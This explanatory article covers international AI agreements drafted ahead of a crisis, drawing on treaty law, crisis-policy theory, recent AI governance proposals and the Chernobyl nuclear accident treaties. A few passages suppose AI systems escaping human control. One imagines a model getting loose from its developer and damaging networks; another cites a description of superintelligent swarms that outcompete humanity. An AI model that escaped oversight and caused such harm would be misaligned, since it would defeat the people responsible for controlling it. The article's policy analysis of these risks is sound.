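# International AI agreements drafted in advance for use after an emergency

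## What a treaty kept in reserve is, and why crises matter

A reserve text is an international agreement, or a draft of one, that people prepare before the event they expect to make its adoption possible. Diplomats have sometimes ended up with one unintentionally, because talks stalled or too few states ratified a finished treaty, and then found that governments wanted it after a disaster. For example, the nuclear accident treaties that followed the 1986 Chernobyl disaster drew on guidelines written before it.

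Some researchers and policy institutes now want to draft international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) before an emergency, doing deliberately what earlier diplomats did partly by luck. They argue that governments will not accept binding limits on AI in ordinary times but might after a disaster, and that a government in the middle of a disaster has no time to write a treaty from scratch. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, call such agreements "off-the-shelf" or "dormant". The time a dormant agreement saves depends largely on how far governments had taken it before the emergency.

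### Four kinds of reserve text

- A model treaty is a complete treaty text by people who have no mandate from governments to negotiate it, usually academics, lawyers or campaigners. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted one for AI.
- An official draft never adopted comes out of real negotiations between states that broke down or ran out of time. The unfinished protocol to the treaty banning biological weapons belongs here.
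- An adopted treaty awaiting ratification has its final wording, which the negotiating states have formally settled, but not enough states have consented to be bound by it.
- Non-binding guidelines are recommendations that states have accepted, often within an international organisation, without taking on a legal duty. Diplomats can turn them into a treaty by rewriting "should" as "shall" and adding the clauses that every treaty needs.

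The boundaries are not firm. A model treaty becomes more like an official draft when a government proposes it.

### From negotiation to entry into force

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out the rules for making treaties. States first negotiate through representatives, who normally carry "full powers", a document from the state's competent authority designating them to act for it. If someone without that authority purports to act for a state, the act has no legal effect under Article 8 unless the state later confirms it. Private drafters of a model treaty therefore cannot commit any state to it, but governments are free to copy their text word for word.

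Negotiators then adopt the text, which settles the wording but does not yet bind anyone. Under Article 9, adoption requires the consent of all the states that took part in drawing up the treaty. At an international conference, it requires the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule.

The next step is ratification, which the Vienna Convention defines as the international act by which a state establishes "its consent to be bound by a treaty". Many governments need their parliament's approval first, and the US president needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate. The treaty then enters into force on the terms set out in its text, commonly after a certain number of states have ratified it.

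A few clauses take effect before the rest of a treaty does. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, notes in its *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) that the clauses on how states consent, on reservations and on the treaty's official record-keeper apply from the moment of adoption. States therefore already know exactly how to join an adopted treaty held in reserve.

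Preparing a treaty in advance mainly saves drafting time. Drafters have to define the activities the treaty covers, describe the inspectorate, say how new members join, and compile a technical annex of lists, numbers and definitions. This is slow work even among people who agree. If governments wrote the text themselves, preparation also saves some bargaining, because the wording records compromises they have already made. Governments still have to decide whether to be bound by the treaty.

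| Reserve text | Done before the emergency | Left to do after it |
|---|---|---|
| Model treaty | Drafting, by people who speak for no state | Negotiation, adoption, ratification |
| Official draft never adopted | Drafting and much of the bargaining | Settling the disputed points, adoption, ratification |
| Adopted treaty awaiting ratification | Drafting, bargaining and adoption | Ratification by enough states |
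| Non-binding guidelines | Technical content that governments have accepted as advice | Turning advice into duties, adoption, ratification |

Every row of the table still includes ratification, which can take far longer than drafting. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations*, a companion to the 1969 convention, was finished in March 1986 and had still not entered into force when the International Law Commission completed its guide thirty-five years later. The delay shows that finishing a text does not by itself bring it into force, but it is weak evidence about how governments would act in an emergency, because no emergency was pressing them to ratify this technical treaty.

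### Provisional application

States have one lawful way to act on a treaty before ratification is complete. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention lets them apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. A state can end the arrangement for itself by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party, unless they have all agreed on a different way to leave.

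The International Law Commission concluded that provisional application binds the states concerned to apply the treaty in good faith, and that a state that breaches this duty is responsible under international law. Provisional application does not create all the rights and obligations that come with full consent, and its name reflects this difference. The UN Secretariat's *Provisional Application of Treaties* (2013) recounts that the lawyers who first proposed the rule spoke of "provisional entry into force", and that the conference that settled the Vienna Convention changed this to "provisional application".

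Countries can begin applying a treaty provisionally within days of signing it. The European Union and the United Kingdom signed their Trade and Cooperation Agreement on 30 December 2020 and applied it provisionally from 1 January 2021 until the end of April.

An example closer to an emergency is Syria's 2013 declaration that it would provisionally apply the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention has no clause on provisional application, and its negotiators never discussed one. The head of the organisation that runs the convention treated the declaration as a request and had it forwarded to the member states. Neither they nor the organisation objected. The case is a shaky precedent, however, because the Commission's guide now calls for the other states to accept expressly, rather than by silence.

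Drafters of a reserve text can easily include a clause on provisional application and limit it to the provisions that matter most in the first weeks. The treaties on anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and the arms trade all allow some provisions to be applied early. The Commission adds that a treaty's monitoring body may start work during provisional application, which would matter for an AI agreement that relies on inspection.

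The limits on provisional application come mostly from domestic law. The Commission denies that it is "a means of bypassing domestic procedures", and the UN General Assembly, when it welcomed the guide in December 2021, stressed its "essentially voluntary and optional nature". Some states' laws may rule it out. Other states agree to it only as far as their own law permits. Negotiators can write that condition into the treaty, as they did in the Energy Charter Treaty on energy trade and investment. A state that agrees without that condition cannot later excuse a breach by pointing to its own law.

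Leaving is also easy. The Commission declined to require a period of notice, and in some situations a state's departure takes effect as soon as the others receive its notification. A government that joins in a panic may leave once it ends. But states have applied some commodity agreements provisionally for years, past their planned end dates, even though the agreements never entered into force, so provisional application can last where governments want it to. It still requires a political decision that a reserve text cannot supply, which is why advocates of such texts put so much weight on crises.

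### Crises and prepared ideas

The best-known argument for preparing ahead comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who was writing about domestic policy. In a 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), he claimed that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that when it comes "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He concluded that people with unpopular ideas should develop alternatives and keep them available until they become politically possible.

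Friedman offered this as a conviction, without a study behind it. By his own count in the same preface, the United States had ended only one of the fourteen government activities he had called unjustified in 1962, peacetime conscription. On many of the others, policy had moved further from his position. His ideas had been available for twenty years, through the Vietnam War and high inflation, and he thought those experiences had changed American opinion far more than any book had. Having ideas available may be necessary for policy to change, but it was clearly not enough in this case.

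In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, first published in 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon described how a politically impossible measure can become possible. He identified three separate "streams" of activity, which *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, names as problems, policy and politics. Problems are the conditions that officials notice and feel they must deal with, policy is the proposals that specialists work out, and politics includes things like elections and the national mood. When the three come together, a policy window opens, which is a short period in which such a measure can pass.

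The argument for reserve texts rests on the streams moving at different speeds. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that in Kingdon's account, official attention shifts quickly but solutions develop slowly. Ideas circulate in what he called a "policy primeval soup" and go through a "softening", in which specialists revise them and get used to them. Few proposals complete the process in time. Cairney and Zahariadis write that most windows close before anyone has the chance to exploit them, and Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) makes a similar complaint about windows that close before workable solutions have enough evidence behind them. According to a summary of Kingdon's book in the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, a window can close because the crisis passes, key people leave or no single alternative emerges. If that is right, having five competing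 draft AI treaties might be little better than having none.

Kingdon studied the United States federal government, and applying his ideas to treaties is a big step. An international agreement needs problems, proposals and politics to come together in several countries at roughly the same time. A disaster in one country may open a policy window there but leave other governments unmoved, or even pleased at a rival's trouble. Softening up officials is also harder, because they work for states that do not trust each other.

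In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland, also a political scientist, examined earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events". These are sudden, relatively uncommon events that cause harm or suggest greater harm to come, whose damage falls on a particular place or community, and which the public and policymakers learn about at the same time. The last condition leaves officials no quiet period to draft a response, which is much of the appeal of a prepared text. It also makes AI an awkward fit, since a developer may know of a failure well before the public does. Whether the AI incidents of 2026 count as focusing events is open to argument.

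Birkland found that different disasters lead to different politics. The spill from the tanker Exxon Valdez in 1989 caused visible damage and public outrage, and it ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less concrete results, because its effects were hard to see and the politics of nuclear power were already polarised. The comparison suggests that an alarming event does not always lead to new policy. Birkland (2018) later argued that Kingdon's original concept of a focusing event was too broad. He found it appealing to think that events hasten the adoption of policies, but wrote that the idea "deserves careful consideration".

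### Three questions for any reserve text

It matters who drafted the text and with what standing, partly because only authorised representatives can legally commit a state. The other reason is the softening Kingdon describes. Officials who spent years negotiating a draft know why each clause reads as it does and have defended it at home, whereas they may first see a model treaty in the week of the disaster. Private authors have one advantage, since they can include terms that no diplomat yet has instructions to propose.

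Friedman conceded in 1982 that some of his book's examples and details might be out of date, although he thought its main argument was as pertinent as ever. Technical details in treaties can also go out of date, so negotiators often put them in an annex, which is usually easier to amend than the main text. Keeping an annex current is especially hard for AI. A draft may rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. The threshold is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetical steps by a computer. If better methods let developers build an equally dangerous model with less computation, a threshold that was sensible when drafted will not cover that model.

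The shock that gives drafters their chance can also rouse their opponents. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that interest groups often mobilise after a focusing event and try either to expand the issue or to contain it. A text that has been public for years may make the opponents' work easier, because they have had time to study it, pick out the worst clause and organise against it. Keeping the draft private avoids this, but forgoes the long public discussion that Kingdon thought a proposal needed to build acceptance before a policy window opened.

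## Proposals to prepare AI agreements before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues make the fullest case for writing AI agreements ahead of a disaster. Their March 2026 Chatham House paper draws on published research and interviews with crisis experts. Three proposals from 2024 and 2025 also call for preparation, but they would have governments sign something before any disaster happens.

### Why agreement looks impossible now

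The main obstacle, in the authors' view, is the rivalry between the United States and China. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them through its own laws, so it has little reason to accept limits by treaty. Neither rival would trust limits it could not check, but China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its developers' training processes or to model weights, the learned numbers that are enough to run a copy of a model. Smaller countries want investment and access to the technology, so they are reluctant to push for strict rules.

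The international bodies that might break the deadlock are weak. The UN cannot overrule its members on technology, and because it usually works by consensus, its texts move towards what the least willing government will accept. The United States has left several international organisations and agreements, including the World Health Organization (WHO). The European Union hoped that other governments would copy its AI Act, but many have looked to other models.

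Governments also know much less than the companies they would regulate. The UK committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Wilkinson and colleagues claim that major developers spend more than that in a week. Most regulators cannot test advanced models themselves and depend on what developers choose to share. Falling trust in media and science also leaves governments without agreed facts, and a treaty is hard to enforce if its members dispute whether anyone has broken it.

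A disaster would probably not remove all of these obstacles. It might change US officials' minds within days, but it would not supply regulators with engineers, and it could make the Chinese government more secretive about the country's models. Most of the recommendations therefore concern building capacity in advance, and the treaty text is one item among many.

### What earlier crises produced

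Wilkinson and her co-authors do not claim that disasters lead to good rules. They argue that a crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens the people who could normally block them, and that the outcome then depends on four factors:

- Framing. Officials and the public have to see the event as a shared threat, rather than one company's or one country's failure.
- Authority. Some person or body has to be able to decide quickly, and others have to accept its right to do so.
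- Pathways. Governments need existing legal mandates, forums or emergency procedures, because a crisis speeds up the use of these and rarely creates them.
- Incentives. Enough governments and companies have to want the new rules after the panic ends, or the rules will not last.

The authors illustrate these factors with three crises, chosen for their different kinds of response. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments intervened heavily. Banks failed in all the major economies at about the same time, so each government had a reason to cooperate, and experts understood how the losses spread. Central banks and finance ministries already had staff and emergency powers. Governments then replaced the Financial Stability Forum with a stronger Financial Stability Board, and regulators drew up Basel III, a set of international standards for bank capital. The reforms included an automatic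 trigger, a condition agreed in advance that brings duties into effect when it is met. Regulators score the world's largest banks, and a bank that passes a set score faces closer supervision and must hold extra capital. The authors conclude that governance after a crisis works best when it can use existing institutions and expertise.

In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked victims' files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It locked files at over 34 per cent of the trusts in the UK's National Health Service and cost the service £92 million. The UK's new National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the response, partly through informal contacts with private firms, and the government later centralised its handling of such attacks.

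Very little changed internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues say was because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism. They say the attack did make it clearer that hospitals are off limits to state hackers. A UN expert group had developed the relevant norms by 2015, so the attack drew attention to a text that governments already had. This is a modest example of the effect Wilkinson and colleagues hope for in AI.

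One proposal for drafting AI agreements in advance cites COVID-19 as a warning that even a very large crisis may not produce cooperation. Official figures record more than 7 million deaths, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million, yet governments responded separately. Sweden relied on voluntary measures while China imposed mandatory quarantines, and countries competed for vaccines and argued over where the virus came from. The WHO had no enforcement power. States have since adopted a pandemic agreement, but the proposal describes its guidance on vaccine access and financing as either missing or non-binding. It concludes that a crisis is least likely to lead to rules when its origin is disputed, expertise has become politicized, and governments can blame someone.

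They conclude from the three cases that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules when its harm is undeniable and falls on all the major powers alike, and when it happens in a field with respected experts and existing forums. An AI disaster may well not meet these conditions. If an American company lost control of a model that then damaged American networks, China would suffer less and could blame a rival, which would be more like the 2020 pandemic than the 2008 financial crisis.

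Governments did not use a treaty written in advance in any of the three case studies. They relied on central banks, forums and cyber agencies, so the evidence favours preparing institutions more than preparing treaty texts. Three cases picked for variety also cannot show how often disasters lead to no action. The paper mentions climate change as another crisis that has so far brought only inadequate commitments.

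### The off-the-shelf agreement

One model for a prepared text is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The amendment cuts the use of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. The United States led the drafting of a version years before governments reached agreement in 2016. This shows that governments can prepare a draft and adopt it after politics change, although in this case a sudden disaster did not cause the change.

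Wilkinson and colleagues set three conditions for an AI agreement of this kind:

- A fixed core. When the first full draft is on the table, states should already agree on what the agreement covers, its main duties, its legal and technical vocabulary and, in general terms, how to deal with violations.
- Modules around that core. Governments could pick the parts that match the sector and institutions a crisis affects, and amend them later. A banking failure would presumably call for different modules from an engineered pathogen.
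- Existing enforcement bodies. Governments should be ready to monitor and enforce the agreement through organisations that already work, with or without new ones alongside.

Governments would also agree in advance on "red lines", meaning types or levels of AI risk that they consider unacceptable. Crossing one would activate a specific protocol, for example on reporting threats that involve AI-designed biological weapons. Each government would prepare domestic emergency powers, with defined triggers, to demand data from companies or temporarily restrict their systems under court supervision. National AI safety institutes would get a formal role in crisis response. Some of this needs no treaty, since the Financial Stability Board could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks that AI causes.

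The fixed core would be difficult to negotiate because it requires agreement among states that, according to the same authors, cannot agree now. They reply that drafting in calm conditions does not commit anyone to spend money or settle the most contentious questions, so governments can take part as a sign of goodwill. They would leave enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty to the later approval stage. But they also say the United States and China are stuck on enforcement and sovereignty. Drafting in advance would settle definitions and procedures, but leaders would still have to bargain over inspections during an emergency. The authors accept that the use of any draft would depend on political will at the time.

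### Designs that governments would adopt before a crisis

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposes a framework convention for AI. Like the UN climate convention, this treaty would set general aims and institutions and leave specific duties to later agreements, called protocols. It would establish an objective, principles and a Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of member states. The paper suggests nine possible protocols, on subjects such as the military use of AI and the sharing of its benefits. It recommends leaving most new institutions to the protocols so that states can reach agreement quickly.

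They would negotiate a protocol on AI safety early. It would sort AI systems into four tiers by the risk they pose to the world:

- Negligible risk would call for no common rules.
- Manageable risk would call for a licence, based on shared standards.
- Systems of tolerable risk could exist only in a joint international laboratory.
- Nobody could develop a system of unacceptable risk until adequate safety methods became available.

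The tiers do not specify an amount of compute, so their wording should not go out of date as models improve. Someone would still have to decide which tier a model belongs in, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues concede that methods for measuring these risks are at an early stage. They propose that a scientific commission carry out the assessments and that regulators follow the most cautious estimates when scientists disagree.

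A convention like this would respond to a crisis by moving models between tiers. If AI advanced slowly and safety methods improved, few systems would need the joint laboratory. If AI advanced quickly and nobody knew how to control it, many of the most capable systems would move into the laboratory, which would itself refrain from training the most powerful ones. The proposal urges governments to adopt the convention as soon as possible, partly because unprepared governments might respond to a sudden AI crisis with rules that make things worse.

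Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and offered a "conditional" treaty that governments would join in ordinary times. Developers training a model above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of the model, their information security and their internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could impose the treaty's heaviest restriction, a pause in development, only if it found the risks unacceptable.

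The trigger in this design is a finding by auditors, so it can come before a model has harmed anyone. The design therefore depends on the quality of the tests. Scholefield and colleagues report that experts generally regard the evaluation of models as an immature science, and that the UK's own institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also describe a disagreement over the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that does poorly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but that one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. He therefore wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, and Akash Wasil would instead make developers show that a model is safe. Under Righetti's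 approach, a pause would probably be rare and might come late. Under Miotti and Wasil's, it could become the norm, because developers, as the two acknowledge, cannot yet explain how their systems reach conclusions.

National jurisdiction complicates the trigger further. An institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own country, so the institutes would have to accept one another's results. In practice, a decision to pause an American model would depend heavily on the American institute's judgement. China had no official institute when the review came out.

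The review also shows that the drafters are far from a common text. Among the proposals for international agreements that name a compute figure, the thresholds at which rules begin to apply range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. This disagreement is a weakness if policy windows close when no single alternative emerges.

The vaguest proposal has the broadest scientific backing. In September 2024, leading scientists from China and the West met in Venice as part of a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and called for "emergency preparedness agreements". According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), they expected highly capable AI within decades, and possibly much sooner. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they asked for an international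 body to bring together national AI safety authorities. States would adopt a basic set of measures, including model registration, disclosure of information about models, and "tripwires", preset warning signs that a model is becoming dangerous.

Despite the name, these agreements would operate from the day governments signed them. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which reprinted the recommendations, called them the first consensus of its kind between leading scientists from East and West. The signatories included Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of the Turing Award, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. A writer for Futurism complained that the statement was vague about the risks and how they might arise. It also gives little detail on what should happen after a model sets off a tripwire, which is what a government would need most in an emergency.

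| Proposal | Fixed in advance | What brings restrictions into effect | Left to the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf agreement, Wilkinson and colleagues | Scope, main duties, vocabulary, a menu of modules | Governments' approval of the text after a crisis | Approval, choice of modules, enforcement, sharing of costs |
| Framework convention, Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Aims, principles, member states' meeting, four risk tiers | Placement of a system in a higher tier | Moving systems between tiers, new protocols |
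| Conditional treaty, Scholefield and colleagues | Compute threshold, audits, power to pause | Training above the threshold, then a finding of unacceptable risk | The decision to pause |
| Emergency preparedness agreements, IDAIS | Registration, disclosure, tripwires, coordinating body | Governments' agreement to the measures | Most of the response |

Only the off-the-shelf agreement is designed to be held in reserve for a crisis. The other three ask governments to accept duties in ordinary times, which Wilkinson and colleagues consider close to impossible. If they are right, these drafts will also go unused until a disaster. Some of the researchers whose work Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, including Huw Roberts, also doubt that treaties are feasible soon and would rather strengthen existing organisations. Their advice fits the evidence from 2008 rather well.

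### The case for acting now

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". By superintelligence he means swarms of autonomous AI systems that could outcompete humanity and no human could control. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, published the same month, he proposes that countries ban superintelligence at home and then seek bilateral agreements with others, using Western control over advanced chips to check compliance. He wants no global regulator, and he thinks that merely slowing development, as the heads of several AI companies have proposed, would do nothing about the danger.

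His objection is serious for the disasters he has in mind. A plan that begins after a disaster can work only if governments survive and can still control the technology. That is reasonable to expect after a banking failure or a cyberattack, but not after a permanent loss of control, when a treaty would come too late to help.

Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best" and would prefer governments to act before a crisis, so the disagreement is mostly about whether governments will do so. Miotti sees momentum in both the United States and Britain. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have announced American legislation to ban superintelligence. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban. In Britain, Alex Sobel, a member of parliament,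 introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September 2026, and soon afterwards more than 70 parliamentarians called on the prime minister to adopt it. Lord Hunt, a member of the UK's upper house, made a similar case in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* during the AI summit in New Delhi earlier in 2026. He accepted that these are hard times for treaties but thought agreement "not only possible but necessary". He also noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same. These are signs of interest, but none of them commits the United States or China to anything.

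Miotti's own campaign has much in common with the approach he rejects. After the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, Miotti called the public outcry "a prime opportunity" to start work on a ban. By then ControlAI had a bill ready in Britain and had shared another draft with congressional offices in Washington. Chatham House also recommends using a shock to promote a text written beforehand. The two sides differ over how large a shock governments should need before acting.

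Another risk is that a government under pressure to regulate could cite a draft agreement as proof that it takes the danger seriously, and do nothing else. Proposals for early adoption avoid this problem only if governments act on them.

### Whom crisis law serves

Some critics distrust any lawmaking driven by crises. In *International Law: A Discipline of Crisis* (2002), the Australian international lawyer Hilary Charlesworth argued that her profession's fixation on dramatic events distorts the law. In her view, lawyers concentrate on a single incident, take its facts for granted and neglect slower injustices that affect far more people. Her main example was NATO's 1999 bombing campaign over Kosovo.

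Drafting in advance partly answers her, since it gives lawyers years instead of days to study a problem. But drafters still have to choose which disaster to prepare for, and the AI proposals illustrate her concern. Scholefield and colleagues leave out harm to jobs, the environment and global equality because the proposals they review do not directly apply to such problems. Cass-Beggs and colleagues plan protocols on sharing AI's benefits, but they would put safety first, arguing that catastrophic harm could come soon and that governments may find safety easier to agree on.

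In *The Shock Doctrine* (2007), the Canadian writer Naomi Klein argued that advocates of free markets had repeatedly used disasters to push through unpopular policies while the public was too disoriented to resist. She saw Friedman's advice to have ideas ready as the strategy behind this. On her account, a crisis favours whoever is already organised. In AI that is likely to be the companies, which hold most of the information about how their systems fail. Wilkinson and colleagues also cite a report that the digital industry's lobbying budget in Brussels grew by over 50 per cent in four years.

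Advocates of reserve texts can reply that this is a reason to prepare, because a public draft gives governments an alternative to the companies' version. This argument holds only if the drafters represent the public better than the companies do. A few researchers at policy institutes are also an organised minority with a text ready, and voters have not chosen them.

Developing countries suffered from the 2008 banking collapse, which began elsewhere, but had little influence over the new rules because rich countries dominated the institutions that wrote them. Wilkinson and colleagues consider this a failure of the response they otherwise admire most, and warn that the same could happen with AI. They recommend helping poorer countries prepare for crises, with regional centres that share monitoring and forensic equipment. They also want countries such as India, Singapore and Switzerland to provide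 neutral places to negotiate.

Early drafting could help or hurt weaker states. If many states negotiate a text over several years, weaker ones have time to find allies and win changes. If a few states or institutes write it alone, everyone else receives a finished text in the middle of an emergency, when objecting looks irresponsible. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want a globally representative process to make decisions about worldwide risks, but they would also let a core group adopt the safety protocol first and extend it to all countries later. Miotti goes furthest, calling for "a coalition of strong countries" to ban superintelligence at home and make sure that no one else builds it. Countries outside the coalition would then live under a ban they had no vote on.

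## How Chernobyl turned existing guidelines into two treaties

In 1986, five months after the accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine, governments adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents. Much of the wording came from guidelines that experts had written in 1983 and 1984. Advocates of reserve texts hope governments will do roughly the same with AI. The Early Notification Convention obliges a state to warn others of an accident whose radioactivity could harm them, and the Assistance Convention sets the terms on which states help one another after an accident. Governments negotiated both at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

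### Guidelines in place of a treaty

In the mid-1960s, about twenty years before Chernobyl, the IAEA worked on a multilateral agreement on emergency assistance but gave it up as unattainable, according to three of the agency's lawyers in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). In 1967 it instead sent its members model agreements that neighbouring states could copy, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, a 1987 overview for the IAEA's magazine. Four Nordic countries had already signed a regional agreement in 1963, and other European neighbours signed bilateral ones from 1977.

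The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 revived interest in a worldwide treaty on the legal terms of emergency help, and the United States began pressing for one in 1981. According to *International Response to Nuclear Power Reactor Safety Concerns* (1985), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, foreign engineers might face lawsuits if their advice made an accident worse, and local authorities might try to tax or seize their equipment. State Department officials doubted that any country would send help without protection from such claims.

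Some European governments questioned the need for a treaty. As a compromise, the IAEA's Board of Governors, its executive body, asked a group of experts in February 1982 to study the matter. Experts from 31 member states met that summer and accepted the substance of the American proposals, but advised putting them in a reference document because states might take a long time to develop and accept a treaty.

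The IAEA then issued two sets of guidelines. *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) covers control, costs and liability when one state helps another. *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) covers what neighbours should tell each other, and when. The experts intended the 1984 guidelines for use in an emergency. The introduction recommends the provisions as a model for agreements between neighbours, and adds that two states could agree to them on the spot after an accident. The IAEA's lawyers recall that officials chose advisory rules first, thinking that negotiators might later build a binding treaty on them.

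These guidelines had an official standing that privately drafted AI treaties lack. The Board authorised the work, and every member state could send experts to the 1982 and 1983 meetings on assistance. The Soviet Union took part in the meetings of 1982 and 1984.

Governments still refused to make the rules binding. GAO reports that some worried about open-ended liabilities and the effort of negotiating and ratifying a treaty. Many thought that a global treaty would intrude on matters within their own jurisdiction, such as reactor safety regulation. The IAEA's lawyers point out that aircraft and ships had long been subject to binding international safety rules, but a nuclear plant stays inside one country. Of the 56 countries that answered an IAEA questionnaire in 1982, 44 indicated that they might not be able to handle a major radiation accident alone. Even so, the State Department saw "no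 prospect of an imminent change" when GAO published its report in September 1985, less than seven months before Chernobyl.

### Five months from accident to adoption

The main dates come from IAEA documents, including the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the Board's report to the agency's members:

- 26 April 1986: the accident at Chernobyl.
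- 21 May: the Board decides to convene government experts to draft two agreements.
- 21 July to 15 August: experts from 62 member states, with representatives of ten international organisations, write both drafts in Vienna.
- 24 to 26 September: the IAEA's members meet in special session. They adopt both treaties on the last day and open them for signature.
- 27 October: the Early Notification Convention enters into force.
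- 26 February 1987: the Assistance Convention enters into force.

The drafting took less than four weeks. The treaties then entered into force quickly because each needed only three states to consent, followed by a wait of thirty days. A state could consent by signing alone if its own law allowed. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) records that three states did so on the day of adoption.

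Both treaties also let a state apply them provisionally as soon as it signed. The Byelorussian Soviet republic, whose border lies close to the plant, agreed to do so, according to the IAEA list of declarations. Most countries with working nuclear plants said they would observe the notification treaty voluntarily until it took effect, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. The Assistance Convention took longer because many states had to pass legislation first, according to the same report.

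### From "should" to "shall"

The table compares the guidelines with the two treaties. The treaty texts are in the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) and the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

| Subject | Guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | Conventions of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Events to report | A potential or actual release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" (para. 3.1) | A release, actual or likely, that may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State" (Notification, Art. 1) |
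| Contents of a report | Seven items, including the facility, the release, the weather and protective measures (para. 4.3.2) | Nearly the same items, plus the cause and the predicted behaviour of the release (Notification, Art. 5) |
| Use of the information | Recipients keep it confidential (para. 4.3.4) | Recipients use it freely unless the sender gave it in confidence (Notification, Art. 5) |
| Control of foreign help | The requesting state has overall control on its territory (para. 2.1) | The same (Assistance, Art. 3) |
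| Costs | The requesting state pays unless the two agree otherwise (para. 5.1) | The helper may work for free or charge, and considers the needs of developing countries (Assistance, Art. 7) |
| Lawsuits over the help | The requesting state defends the helper against claims (paras 6.1–6.3) | The same, but a state may opt out when it joins (Assistance, Art. 10) |
| Disputes | Consultation, then arbitration if any party asks (paras 10.1–10.2) | Consultation, then after a year arbitration or the International Court of Justice, with an opt-out (Assistance, Art. 13; Notification, Art. 11) |

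The treaties resemble the guidelines so closely that the drafters must have worked from them, and the preamble of the Assistance Convention mentions the IAEA's work on the guidelines. In places the drafters copied whole phrases, as in the clauses on ending assistance and on settling disputes by negotiation "or by any other peaceful means". Much of their work was changing "should" to "shall", but under Article 3 of the Assistance Convention, a country that sends personnel still only "should" name someone to take charge of them.

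The 1985 guidelines called for a report when a release was possible, but the Notification Convention requires one only when a release is likely. The guidelines also had a long section on joint planning, covering shared exercises, compatible protective measures and arrangements for evacuating people across borders. None of this became a duty, and Article 9 of the convention only permits neighbours to consider further agreements.

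The Assistance Convention added a duty for states to tell the IAEA, within their capabilities, which experts and equipment they could offer. A state that receives a request for help must answer promptly, but it may refuse. The 1984 guidelines did not require states to offer assistance either.

### What the treaties left out

The most visible gap concerned nuclear weapons. The Notification Convention covers reactors "wherever located", fuel plants, waste, and radioactive power sources in space. It does not cover accidents with weapons, which the IAEA Bulletin (1998) calls the only exception to the duty to notify. Many governments objected, according to the Los Angeles Times, and the five states with nuclear weapons responded with a political pledge, outside the treaty, to disclose any weapons accident likely to affect a neighbour. Haste probably explains little of this gap, because the five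 states would have guarded their military secrets just as closely in a longer negotiation. The guidelines also had no wording on weapons that negotiators could reuse, since they dealt with nuclear facilities that had an emergency plan.

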